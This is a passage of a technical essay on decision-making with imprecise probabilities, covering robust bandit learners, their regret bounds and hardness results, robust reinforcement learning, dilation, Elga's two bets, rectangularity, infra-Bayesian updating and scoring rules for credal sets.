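The learner starts with B, because $h_B$ has the higher value. It keeps playing B as long as the payoffs are consistent with $h_B$, allowing for bad luck. If $h_B$ is true, the chance that the total payoff from $n$ plays falls below

$$0.7n - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, n \ln(1/\delta)}$$

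is at most $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 1%, the learner drops $h_B$ if B has paid less than about 55 after 100 plays, or less than about 6,850 after 10,000. (A learner that checks after every round needs a somewhat larger allowance, since it has more chances to drop a true hypothesis by accident.)

If B yields no reward, the learner drops $h_B$ after five rounds and moves to A. If B yields 0.5 per round on average, dropping $h_B$ takes about 58 rounds, and the learner earns about 6 less in total than it would at the 0.6 per round that $h_A$ guarantees. This is roughly the largest loss that testing $h_B$ can cause, because the learner rules out a worse arm sooner and loses less per round on a better one. If B yields 0.65 on average, the learner needs over 900 rounds to drop $h_B$, but it earns more than 0.6 per round in the meantime.

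Now suppose both hypotheses are true. A learner that settled on A might earn exactly 0.6 per round, which is all that $h_A$ guarantees. But its regret against $h_B$, which is also true, is 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. This regret grows in proportion to $T$, so the learner fails. As Appel and Kosoy point out, low regret against every hypothesis in $H$ requires average reward to approach or exceed the highest value of any true hypothesis, which here is 0.7.

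The learner doesn't have to do better than that. If A actually gives a reward of 0.95, a learner that keeps choosing B for a reward of 0.7 has no regret, because no hypothesis in $H$ guarantees 0.95.

### Optimism about hypotheses, pessimism within them

If $C$ is the set of hypotheses that the learner hasn't yet dropped, its choice in the small case solves

$$\max_{h \in C}\;\max_{x \in X}\;\min_{p \in h(x)} E_p\big(r(x,\cdot)\big).$$

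The first maximum is optimistic because the learner acts on whichever surviving hypothesis guarantees the best result, while the minimum is pessimistic because the learner relies only on that guarantee.

The difference in attitude makes sense because the true hypothesis stays fixed, so a mistake about it is worth discovering. The learner either gets the reward it expected from the optimistic choice or gets evidence against the hypothesis and can drop it. But what the hypothesis leaves open may change from round to round, so a good result in one round doesn't guarantee a good result in the next.

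Pessimism at both levels could prevent learning. Suppose there is a third arm that always pays 0.4, and an agent pools the two hypotheses into one credal set and applies maximin expected utility separately in each round. Arm A might pay nothing if only $h_B$ is true, and B might pay nothing if only $h_A$ is true. Even the best random mixture of A and B guarantees only about 0.32, so the agent takes 0.4 every time and never finds out which of them is better, while the optimistic learner ends up with at least 0.6. The agent fails to explore because it judges each round separately. An agent that ranked plans for the whole game by their worst case would also explore if the game were long enough.

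In the terms used for single choices, the learner limits regret across hypotheses and maximises the worst case within each one. This seems sensible for a system that can tolerate failed experiments. It will act on a promising hypothesis without being sure of it, and abandon the hypothesis if the predicted reward doesn't arrive.

Kosoy's own algorithm follows this pattern for a large class of problems, and its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. In some cases, where the hypotheses differ by a clear gap, it grows only as a power of $\log T$. But the thesis doesn't establish how long the learner would take to work out which arm to play.

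### The ellipsoid learner

Kosoy and Pathak take up the question of computing time for a special case, linear robust bandits. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, which may have many dimensions, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome $m$ of arm $x$ has to satisfy:

$$Cm + Bx + d = 0.$$

The learner doesn't know the matrices $B$ and $C$ or the vector $d$. If there are fewer equations than dimensions, the equations allow a range of possible averages, and the adversary chooses among them. The solution set must not be too close to tangent to the outcome ball, because a small error in the equations could then change the range greatly.

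The two-armed case doesn't have this form, since "at least 0.7" is an inequality. Kosoy warns that simple problems in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. The two-armed case is easy because the learner has only two arms to try. With a million arms, and for each arm a hypothesis that it pays at least 0.7, testing one arm would reveal nothing about the others. Equations that cover all the arms let the learner apply what it learns from one arm to the others.

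Write $w(x,m) = (1, x, m)$. For the true hypothesis, every possible pair of arm and average outcome gives a vector in one linear subspace $\mathcal{L}$, so learning the hypothesis amounts to learning $\mathcal{L}$. Without noise, the learner could add one direction at a time as it observed them. Real outcomes scatter around their average, so the learner instead keeps an ellipsoid

$$E_V = \{w : w^\top V^{-1} w \le 1\}$$

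and stretches it towards what it has seen. It may never learn the whole of $\mathcal{L}$, but the directions it misses are ones the adversary hasn't used.

The learner works in blocks of $n$ rounds. It starts with $V$ equal to the identity matrix divided by $n$, a small ball that contains no possible observation, and then repeats these steps:

1. For each arm $x$, it treats an average outcome $m$ as possible if $w(x,m)$ lies in the ellipsoid.
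2. If some arm has no possible averages, it picks that arm in order to learn about it. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest worst-case reward over the averages it considers possible.
3. It plays that arm for the whole block and computes the average outcome $\bar{y}$.
4. If $\bar{w} = w(x, \bar{y})$ lies outside the ellipsoid, it replaces $V$ with $V + \bar{w}\bar{w}^\top$, which stretches the ellipsoid to include $\bar{w}$.

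The learner is optimistic because it considers an outcome possible only after seeing something like it. It therefore tends to overlook bad outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, and so to overestimate the worst-case value.

The regret bound follows from counting two kinds of block. When a block stretches the ellipsoid, the learner may lose up to about $n$, but each stretch more than doubles the determinant of $V$, so there can be only about $\log n$ of them. In any other block the average outcome was one the learner already considered possible, so the reward was at least the worst case it had calculated. That figure falls below $V^*$ by at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret is

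$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and setting $n = T^{2/3}$ balances the two terms. For a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and the regret is on the order of 20,000, or 2% of a reward unit per round.

Choosing the arm is the hard part to compute, because it requires a maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum. This leaves one larger maximisation with a fixed number of quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the balls have. Daniel Bienstock's algorithm can solve such problems to high accuracy in polynomial time.

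### A faster learner

The first learner wastes time because it finishes every block, even when early results have already shown that something is wrong. Kosoy and Pathak's second learner replaces the edge of the ellipsoid with a penalty, much as variational preferences replaced the edge of the credal set. It scores each arm by

$$U(x) = \min_{y \in D}\left[r(x,y) + \lambda\, w(x,y)^\top V^{-1} w(x,y)\right]$$

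and plays the arm with the highest score. The penalty is large for outcomes unlike anything the learner has seen. It recomputes the average outcome after every round and ends the block as soon as $n\,\bar{w}^\top V^{-1}\bar{w}$ reaches 1, where $n$ is now the number of rounds played in the block so far. A surprising result can end a block within a few rounds, while an arm that behaves as expected can run for a long time.

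Each block adds at most about $\lambda$ to the regret, plus about $1/\lambda$ for every round in it. There are about $\log T$ blocks, so the total is roughly $\lambda + T/\lambda$, and setting $\lambda = \sqrt{T}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, the regret is about 2,000 instead of 20,000, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The same duality method keeps the computing time polynomial.

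No learner can do much better. Linear robust bandits include ordinary linear bandits, in which the hypothesis fixes every arm's average reward exactly, and earlier work proved that worst-case regret there must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. The new bound matches this rate except for logarithmic factors.

Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved most of the first bound themselves and that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, used their notes to improve it to $\sqrt{T}$. They also directed AI models in drafting the detailed proofs in the appendix. The paper dates from October 2026, so other mathematicians have had little time to check it.

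### Small changes that make the problem hard

The efficient learner depends heavily on the shapes of the sets. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several modest generalisations are NP-hard, so no efficient learner exists for them unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

The first change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all ways to divide a probability of 1 among a list of possibilities. A simplex is the natural shape when each round ends in one of several distinct results, such as success, failure or a request for help. The proof encodes a known hard problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Under this encoding, finding the best arm also finds the best division.

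Replacing the ball of arms with a polytope has the same effect. A cube in $n$ dimensions has only $2n$ faces but $2^n$ corners, and each corner can stand for one way of dividing a network. A simplex of arms avoids this problem because it has so few corners that the learner can treat each one as a separate option.

In the third case, the sets are still balls, but the arm can change the coefficients that multiply the outcome in the equations. This is enough to encode the problem of finding a clique, a group of points that are all linked to one another.

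In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. A fourth construction shows that learning can be hard even when this planning step is easy. Each arm and each hypothesis corresponds to a group of $k$ points, and the best arm for a hypothesis is the one with the same group. But the adversary can show the learner the same network every round, and the learner can then achieve low regret only by finding a clique in it.

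These results concern how the work grows as problems get larger, so they don't rule out small applications. One of Kosoy's examples is a doctor who adjusts a patient's medicines each month and watches for three symptoms, one of them unpredictable. Three symptoms have eight combinations, which may well be manageable, but thirty would have about a billion. It isn't clear that the efficient special case covers much of what an AI system would face in open-ended tasks.

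### Robust reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects the situation the learner faces next. Appel and Kosoy partly account for this by treating a whole episode as one round. The learner picks a policy for the episode, and the outcome is everything that happens during it.

Their main tool measures how much reward a learner could be missing without finding out. It extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had devised for ordinary hypotheses. Let $\overline{M}$ be the learner's current estimate of the environment, and let $f^M(a)$ be the worst-case expected reward of action $a$ under hypothesis $M$. The new version, the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, is

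$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(H, \overline{M}) = \min_{p}\,\max_{\mu}\left\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max f^M - f^{\overline{M}}(a)\big] \;:\; \mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\overline{M}(a) \to M(a))\big] \le \varepsilon^2\right\}.$$

The learner chooses $p$, a distribution over actions. An imaginary opponent then chooses $\mu$, weights on the hypotheses that sum to at most 1. Both expectations use $p$ for the action $a$ and $\mu$ for the hypothesis $M$. The first expectation is the gap between what the weighted hypotheses guarantee and what the learner expects to get. Under the condition, the learner's actions would barely distinguish those hypotheses from its estimate. If the coefficient is small, the learner can choose actions that either earn nearly as much as any plausible hypothesis guarantees or produce evidence against those that guarantee more.

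The distance $D$ measures only how far the learner's predictions fall outside what $M$ allows, so it is zero whenever $M$ allows them all. For example, a prediction that arm B will pay 0.8 has distance zero from the hypothesis that B pays at least 0.7, even though the hypothesis also allows other payoffs.

Appel and Kosoy show that regret is at most about $2T$ times the largest value of this coefficient over possible estimates, plus a term for estimation errors. The allowance $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the first term grows as $\sqrt{T}$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no learner can keep regret below $T^a$ for any $a < 1$. Between these cases, the upper and lower bounds don't match.

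Partial hypotheses also create a new kind of estimation error. Suppose B reliably gives a reward of 0.8 and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. This prediction is consistent with the hypothesis that B gives at least 0.7, so nothing corrects it. Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that, if the hypothesis is true, makes money whenever the market's predictions conflict with it. An extra bettor makes money when the market overestimates the reward. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth can't grow. No bettor can therefore keep winning, which limits both kinds of error.

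They apply this to tabular problems, in which one can list all the states and actions. Each state and action has a credal set of possible next states and rewards. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ episodes, the new bound on regret is

$$\tilde{O}\big(H\sqrt{S^3 A T}\big), \quad\text{compared with an earlier}\quad \tilde{O}\big(H^2 (S A T^2)^{1/3}\big),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The earlier result allowed larger total rewards, which accounts for one of its factors of $H$. With that factor removed, the new bound is lower only when $T$ is greater than about $S^7 A$. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes. The improvement from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$ is a real theoretical advance, but a system with a modest amount of experience might never benefit from it.

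The method also has no known efficient algorithm, and it is an open question whether one exists with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Appel and Kosoy mention an efficient algorithm for a related game, but it requires the learner to see what its opponent did. In their setting, the opponent usually stands for parts of the world that the learner can't observe.

### What the guarantees leave out

At least one hypothesis still has to be true. This requirement is much easier to satisfy than realizability, since a hypothesis can leave almost everything open. But such a hypothesis guarantees very little, and so does low regret against it. Someone has to supply true hypotheses that are strong enough to be useful.

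The learner also knows the reward function from the start, so these results are relevant to changed conditions and to rules that fit only by chance, but they do not address reward misspecification.

A long record of good results can also make the learner slow to notice a change. Suppose arm B yields 0.7 per round for 10,000 rounds and then yields nothing. If the learner applies the 1% rule above to the whole record, it will play B about 220 more times before dropping $h_B$. Its regret against $h_A$ will still be negative because of its earlier rewards, but those rewards don't make up for the later losses if the early rounds were training and the later ones are the deployment that matters. The learner could test recent rounds separately to detect the change sooner.

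The most serious omission is irreversible mistakes. In a robust bandit, each arm has the same credal set in every round, so nothing the learner does can permanently remove a good option. In the reinforcement learning results, every episode starts again from the same state. Without such resets, low regret may be impossible. For example, a learner might face two levers without knowing which is which, where one gives a reward of 1 every time and the other ends all further rewards. If it knew which was which, it could earn 1 per round, but it can find out only by pulling a lever, and pulling neither earns nothing. Whatever the learner does, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is at least $T/2$ under one of the two hypotheses.

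Optimism makes this worse, because it leads the learner to try whichever option looks most promising. Suppose the system in the running example faces the same choice many times. One hypothesis is that conditions match with probability at least 0.8 in every round, so that proceeding is worth at least 4 and beats deferring. If the real probability is 0.6, the system will proceed about 58 times before it drops the hypothesis, with about 23 mismatches at −20 each. It loses about 290 compared with deferring throughout, which is negligible when spread over a million rounds. The experiment may be worthwhile if a mismatch means a file that someone can restore from a backup. But if a mismatch means a death, the later rounds can't make up for it, and the system needs some other reason to rule out proceeding before it starts to learn.

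## Whether beliefs held as sets stay consistent over time

An agent that keeps learning has to carry out plans it made before its latest evidence came in. It is dynamically consistent if it still prefers its earlier plan after each observation. An agent with a single credence is dynamically consistent as long as it updates by Bayes' rule and its goals stay the same, but an agent with a credal set may not be, even if it updates every distribution in the set correctly.

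### Dilation

Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. Let $H$ be the claim that it landed heads, and let $Y$ be an unrelated claim about which the agent knows nothing, so that the probability $y$ of $Y$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent then learns only whether the two claims agree, meaning that both are true or both are false. If $A$ stands for agreement,

$$P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}y + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-y) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(H \mid A) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}y}{\tfrac{1}{2}} = y, \qquad P(H \mid \neg A) = 1-y.$$

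Before the agent learns whether the claims agree, every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of one half. Afterwards, the probability is $y$ if they agree and $1-y$ if they don't, and either could be anything from 0 to 1. So in either case, the agent's credence in heads spreads from one half to the whole interval, an effect statisticians call dilation.

It looks less strange if $Y$ is the claim that a detector is right. Suppose the probability that conditions match those of training is known to be one half, and an untested detector reports a match. Conditions match if the detector is always right and don't match if it is always wrong. An agent with no idea how reliable the detector is can't say how likely a match is after the report. A precise Bayesian who thinks the detector is as likely to be right as wrong would stay at one half.

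The philosopher Roger White argues that dilation shows a fault in imprecise credences. The agent knows in advance that its credence in heads will become the whole interval whatever it learns. If a credence should match what one expects it to be later, the agent should have that credence already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the interval leaves out part of the belief. In Joyce's committee, the member with $y = 0.9$ moves to 0.9 after agreement and to 0.1 after disagreement, which average to one half. Every member therefore satisfies White's principle. The agent's credence that the coin landed heads and $Y$ is true was also imprecise from the start, ranging from 0 to one half.

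Sets can also be too rigid. If an agent's credence in a hypothesis covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, it still does after any evidence short of proof. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares the standard updating rule, which updates every member of the set separately, with Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. It finds this failure in the standard rule and one of the other two. It also finds that the same evidence can widen a range under one of those two and narrow it under the other. A slightly narrower starting range allows much more learning under the standard rule. For example, evidence that is 100 times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false moves a range of 0.01 to 0.99 to about 0.50 to 0.9999.

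### Paying to avoid free evidence

The reply to White seems right about what the agent believes. But a maximin agent judges each option by the probability function in its set that gives the lowest expected utility, and dilation makes that lowest value much lower.

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a precise Bayesian. If $e$ ranges over the things the agent might learn and $a$ over its options, then

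$$\sum_e p(e)\,\max_a E_p(a \mid e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e p(e)\,E_p(a \mid e) = \max_a E_p(a).$$

The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. The inequality holds because an agent that has seen the evidence can still make the choice it would have made without it.

Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Without any evidence, the bet has an expected value of 2.5 under every distribution, so a maximin agent accepts. If the agent first learns whether the two claims agree, the expected value becomes $25y - 10$ after agreement and $15 - 25y$ after disagreement. The lower expectation is −10 in both cases, so the agent declines and gets nothing. An agent that foresees this will pay up to 2.5 to avoid learning whether the claims agree.

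No member of the committee would recommend paying. The member with $y = 0.2$ would decline after agreement and accept after disagreement, for an average of 5, and every member expects at least 2.5 from seeing the evidence. The agent goes wrong by assuming $y = 0$ after agreement and $y = 1$ after disagreement, although $y$ is the same in both cases. In the game against nature, nature chooses $y$ once when the agent judges a plan in advance, but updating lets nature choose again after the evidence comes in.

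An agent that doesn't look ahead does worse, because it accepts the bet before learning whether the claims agree. Once it learns this, the bet has a lower expectation of −10 either way, so the agent pays 9 to cancel and loses 9 for certain. Separate buying and selling prices protect an agent from a Dutch book when all the bets come at once, but not when they come in this sequence.

Permissive rules are less affected. They allow the agent to either accept or decline after seeing the evidence, so the agent might give up the 2.5 but doesn't have to.

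### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, found a problem that needs no new evidence at all. Someone tells an agent that it is about to receive two offers, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses \$10 if $H$ is true and wins \$15 if it isn't.
- Bet B wins \$15 if $H$ is true and loses \$10 if it isn't.

The agent cares only about money and learns nothing about $H$ between the two bets. Accepting both yields \$5 whether or not $H$ is true, so refusing both is worse. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one.

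An agent with a precise credence $p$ in $H$ always accepts at least one of the two bets. Bet A has an expected value of $15 - 25p$, so the agent accepts it if $p$ is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of $25p - 10$, so the agent accepts it if $p$ is above 0.4. If an agent's credence instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of bet A ranges from −5 to 12.5 and that of bet B from −7.5 to 10. If this agent considers each bet separately, a permissive rule lets it refuse both, and maximin expected utility requires it to.

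Elga argues that no rule for imprecise credences avoids this without an unacceptable drawback. The agent could use the midpoint of its range, 0.45, and set a value of exactly \$45 on a ticket that pays \$100 if $H$ is true. But it would be odd for evidence too weak to support a precise credence to support a precise price.

The agent could instead narrow its range whenever it acts. After refusing A, it would have credences from 0.6 to 0.8 and would then accept B. Elga objects that this changes its beliefs without any evidence. Under the same rule, someone who could permissibly wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

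That leaves rules that apply to the whole sequence. The agent might plan to accept B when it refuses A, or it might count refusing both as irrational even though each refusal is permissible. Elga replies by comparing two cases in which Sally, who cares only about money, is offered B. In one she has already refused A, and in the other she was never offered A. Accepting or refusing B has the same consequences in both cases, so he argues that she can't be rationally required to accept B in one and free to refuse it in the other.

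### Replies to Elga

One reply is that refusing both bets isn't irrational. Levi accepted this consequence of his own theory because he didn't think an agent had to use the same permissible distribution for every choice. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think a rule that merely permits the refusal can be legitimate. They also point out that similar reasoning would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets.

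This is a fair defence of imprecise credences as a state of belief, but it is less useful to someone designing an AI system. If the designers know that both offers are coming, they can foresee the missed \$5 and would want a rule that prevents this.

Another reply is that Elga was wrong about maximin. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that some rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both bets. Maximin expected utility is one, if the agent looks ahead. If the agent has accepted A, it will accept B, because holding both bets guarantees \$5, while the lowest expected value of holding A alone is −\$5. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B and get nothing. It can foresee this when it considers A, so it accepts A and then B.

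Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdrew his criticism of maximin on these grounds. He added that the rule still has surprising consequences, since it can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Looking ahead therefore solves the problem of the two bets but not the one that dilation causes, where the agent pays to stay ignorant because it correctly predicts its own later choices.

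### Committing to a plan in advance

A maximin agent could avoid both problems by choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it. In the coin case, the plan of taking the bet whatever the agent learns has an expected value of 2.5 under every distribution, so the agent never needs to avoid the evidence. More generally, free evidence can't make the best plan worse, because one available plan is to ignore it.

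Under permissive rules, comparing whole plans also rules out refusing both bets. Accepting both is worth \$5 more than refusing both under every distribution, so refusing both isn't maximal. The other three plans remain. Accepting only A is best if $p$ is below 0.4, accepting both is best between 0.4 and 0.6, and accepting only B is best above 0.6.

A system that makes ten yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two actions has $2^{1024}$ possible plans, because each plan specifies an action for each of 1,024 possible records. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, show when an agent can avoid comparing every plan. The agent starts at the last choice, discards every continuation that its rule excludes there, and works backwards, comparing only the plans that remain. They prove that under maximality and E-admissibility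 this leaves exactly the same plans as comparing all of them. The proof assumes finitely many states, each with a positive probability under every distribution in the set.

In their example, a walker can take a waterproof or leave it behind, and can first buy a weather forecast for 0.5 units of utility. Without the forecast, neither choice is better than the other under every probability function in the credal set. Buying the forecast and following it beats every other plan, so a permissive agent can have good reason to buy evidence.

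Huntley and Troffaes also show that the shortcut fails for maximin expected utility. In the coin case, working backwards discards the bet after agreement and again after disagreement. The only plan left is to decline, worth 0, although betting regardless is worth 2.5. (The same happens if $y$ runs only from 0.1 to 0.9, which satisfies their assumption about positive probabilities.)

Even a permissive agent has to remember its plan. After it refuses A, accepting B and refusing B are both permissible if it considers only B. Elga's argument about Sally applies here, because he thinks a broken plan matters only if the agent minds breaking it. The objection is weaker for an AI system whose designers choose the plan and build the system to follow it, since the system then has no fresh choice to make. Designers have a reason to do this because systems that keep to good plans get better results.

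The designers must still anticipate everything the system might observe. If the system observes something that no distribution in its set allowed for, the plan may be useless, and following it could be dangerous. Commitment also protects only against harm from free evidence, so a maximin agent may still refuse a test that costs very little.

### Restricting the set

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the credal set so that the conflict can't arise. Their condition is called rectangularity. Suppose the agent will learn whether $A$ is true. The set is rectangular if, for any members $p$, $q$ and $q'$, it also contains the distribution

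$$r(\cdot) = p(A)\,q(\cdot \mid A) + p(\neg A)\,q'(\cdot \mid \neg A).$$

In other words, the set must allow every combination of a probability for $A$, a belief after learning $A$ and a belief after learning that $A$ is false. Nature can then choose a different worst case after each observation without leaving the set. The lower expectation of any plan $f$ breaks up accordingly:

$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in P}\left[p(A)\,\underline{E}(f \mid A) + p(\neg A)\,\underline{E}(f \mid \neg A)\right].$$

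If changing what the agent does after one observation raises the lower expectation given that observation, the change can't lower the value of the whole plan. A maximin agent can therefore work backwards and reach the plan it would have chosen at the start.

In the coin case, the agent becomes consistent by giving up its knowledge that the coin is fair. Its original set isn't rectangular, because $y$ has to be the same after agreement and after disagreement. To make the set rectangular, the agent must allow a value $y$ in one case and an unrelated value $y'$ in the other. Its initial probability for heads then becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}y + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-y')$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent no longer pays to avoid the evidence, but only because it now refuses the bet from the start.

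Much the same happens with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the agent will first learn whether the ball is yellow. In the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1 instead of being exactly 1/3, while the probability of black still ranges from 0 to 2/3. The agent still prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, because its lower expectation is higher. But the lower expectation of a bet on black or yellow falls from 2/3 to 0, while that of a bet on red or yellow stays at 1/3. The agent now prefers the bet on red or yellow, so it no longer makes the common pair of choices that motivated the rule.

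The enlarged set also depends on what the agent expects to learn and in what order. Two agents who know the same things about the urn's contents need different sets if they will learn different things first. It is odd for a belief about the urn to depend on what will be announced and when.

Rectangularity makes more sense when the unknown can change at every step, as it can in the reinforcement learning problems that Appel and Kosoy study. If the unknown is a fixed fault in the system's training, a rectangular set still allows the fault to change after each observation, which makes the system more cautious than its evidence warrants.

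### Carrying the value of other branches

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the original set of distributions but changes how the agent updates it. Kosoy and Appel's update retains two things that mattered to the original plan and that the standard update discards: how much probability each distribution assigned to the evidence, and how well the agent would have done had it seen something else.

They replace each probability distribution with an affine measure, which is a pair $(m, b)$. The measure $m$ gives a non-negative weight to each state, like a probability distribution whose weights needn't add up to 1, and $b$ is a non-negative number called the offset. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the value of an option $f$ under a set $M$ of such pairs is

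$$V_M(f) = \min_{(m,b) \in M}\left[\sum_\omega m(\omega) f(\omega) + b\right].$$

An ordinary credal set is the special case in which the weights add up to 1 and every offset is 0.

Suppose the agent observes an event $L$, and let $g$ be the payoff its plan would have produced outside $L$. The update removes the weight outside $L$ and adds the value it would have produced to the offset:

$$(m, b) \;\mapsto\; \left(m|_L,\;\; b + \sum_{\omega \notin L} m(\omega)\,g(\omega)\right).$$

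Here $m|_L$ is $m$ with all weight outside $L$ set to zero. To put values back on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent then subtracts a constant from every offset and divides all the weights and offsets by another constant. The constants are the same for every pair, so they don't affect how options rank. (If the second constant is zero, nothing the agent does within $L$ can affect its worst case, and the update is undefined.)

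The update is dynamically consistent because, before rescaling, the value of $f$ equals the original value of the plan that yields $f$ inside $L$ and $g$ outside it. The continuation that ranked best at the start therefore still ranks best after the update. If the agent has a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the result agrees with Bayes' rule.

In the coin case, adding 10 to each payoff and dividing by 25 makes a win worth 1, a loss worth 0 and declining worth 0.4. The agent learns that the two claims agree, which has probability one half under every distribution. Values are linear in $y$, so the minimum is at $y = 0$ or $y = 1$. The second term in each sum below is the offset.

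| Plan for disagreement | Choice after agreement | y = 0 | y = 1 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | Bet | 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 |
| Bet | Decline | 0.2 + 0.5 | 0.2 + 0 | 0.2 |
| Decline | Bet | 0 + 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Decline | Decline | 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the agent planned to bet after either observation, it still prefers to bet. Under the distribution with $y = 0$, the bet is now a certain loss, but it would have been a certain win if the claims had disagreed. The offset of 0.5 accounts for this. The agent has no reason to avoid the evidence, and it still knows that the coin was fair.

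The weights also keep a distribution that predicted the evidence poorly from controlling the choice. Suppose one distribution gave the evidence a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, and the plan would have earned 0.5 on average under either if the evidence had been different. The offsets are then 0.25 and 0.495. Option A is worth 0.9 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, so its values are 0.70 and 0.495. Option B is worth 0.2 and 1, so its values are 0.35 and 0.505. The agent compares the lower value of each option, 0.495 and 0.35, and chooses A. Option A's poor result under the second distribution has little effect because that distribution gave the evidence such a low probability. A maximin agent that updated each distribution in the standard way would compare 0 with 0.2 and choose B.

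The main drawback is that the agent's updated beliefs depend on its plans. If it had planned to decline after disagreement, the table shows that it should decline after agreement too, although the coin, the evidence and the original set are the same. The update preserves the ranking of continuations for a given plan but doesn't find the best plan. An agent that starts out planning to decline will see no reason to change half of its plan, even though betting in both cases is better. It has to compare whole plans at some point, as an agent that commits in advance does.

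The updated set also depends on the utility function, so two systems with the same evidence but different goals can end up with different sets. Neither set by itself shows how likely it is that the coin landed heads. That makes it harder to pass beliefs from one system to another, or to give a system a new task after it has started learning. Someone who wants an ordinary probability range must also keep the original credal set and update it separately.

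Some agents don't need the new update. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer introduction to the theory, mostly uses ordinary credal sets and evaluates policies by their worst case. It introduces more general objects for problems such as counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for a small payment. On heads, it gives a large prize, but only to agents it predicts would pay on tails. If the coin lands tails, an agent that considers only the branch it is in will refuse to pay, while one that still counts the value of the heads branch will pay and get nothing back. Paying is the better policy when judged before the toss, but some designers may not want a system that gives up real resources for the sake of something that didn't happen.

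The offset is also only as reliable as the original set. If an observation shows that the set was badly wrong, the agent's estimate of what it would have gained elsewhere was probably wrong too. Dynamic consistency then commits the agent to a plan it no longer has good reason to trust.

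## How a range of probabilities can be scored and calibrated

Every rule for choosing with a credal set depends on the set being reasonable. Checking this requires comparing the set with what happened. Forecasters have long checked single probabilities this way, but their methods are hard to extend to ranges.

### Scoring a single probability

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reward or penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, is the penalty $(q - \omega)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast and $\omega$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster with credence $p$ who reports $q$ expects a penalty of

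$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when $q = p$. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only reporting the true credence minimizes the forecaster's expected penalty, whatever that credence is. With a credence of 0.8, the forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.16 for saying 0.8 and 0.20 for saying 1. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the forecaster would expect 0.32 for saying 0.8 and 0.20 for saying 1, so it would exaggerate.

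De Finetti used scores of this kind in a second argument for the laws of probability. The agent in the earlier example would pay 80 cents for a ticket on a match with training conditions and 30 cents for a ticket on a mismatch. If it reports 0.8 and 0.3, its two Brier penalties add up to 0.13 if conditions match and 1.13 if they don't. Reports of 0.75 and 0.25 would lower these totals to 0.125 and 1.125.

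James Joyce turned this into an argument about belief. He treats the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy, or distance from the truth, so an agent has a reason to obey the laws of probability even if no money is involved. Joyce also thinks weak evidence calls for imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue in *Scoring imprecise credences* that these two views are incompatible.

### How a worst-case forecaster loses its range

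Suppose a forecaster's credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, and it has to report one number. If it reports $q$, its expected Brier penalty under a probability $p$ is $q^2 + p(1-2q)$. At $q = 0.5$ the second term vanishes, so the expected penalty is 0.25 whatever $p$ is. A lower report does worse if $p$ is 0.9, and a higher one does worse if $p$ is 0.2, so 0.5 minimizes the worst-case expected penalty. Reporting the midpoint of the range, 0.55, gives an expected penalty of about 0.28 if $p$ is 0.2.

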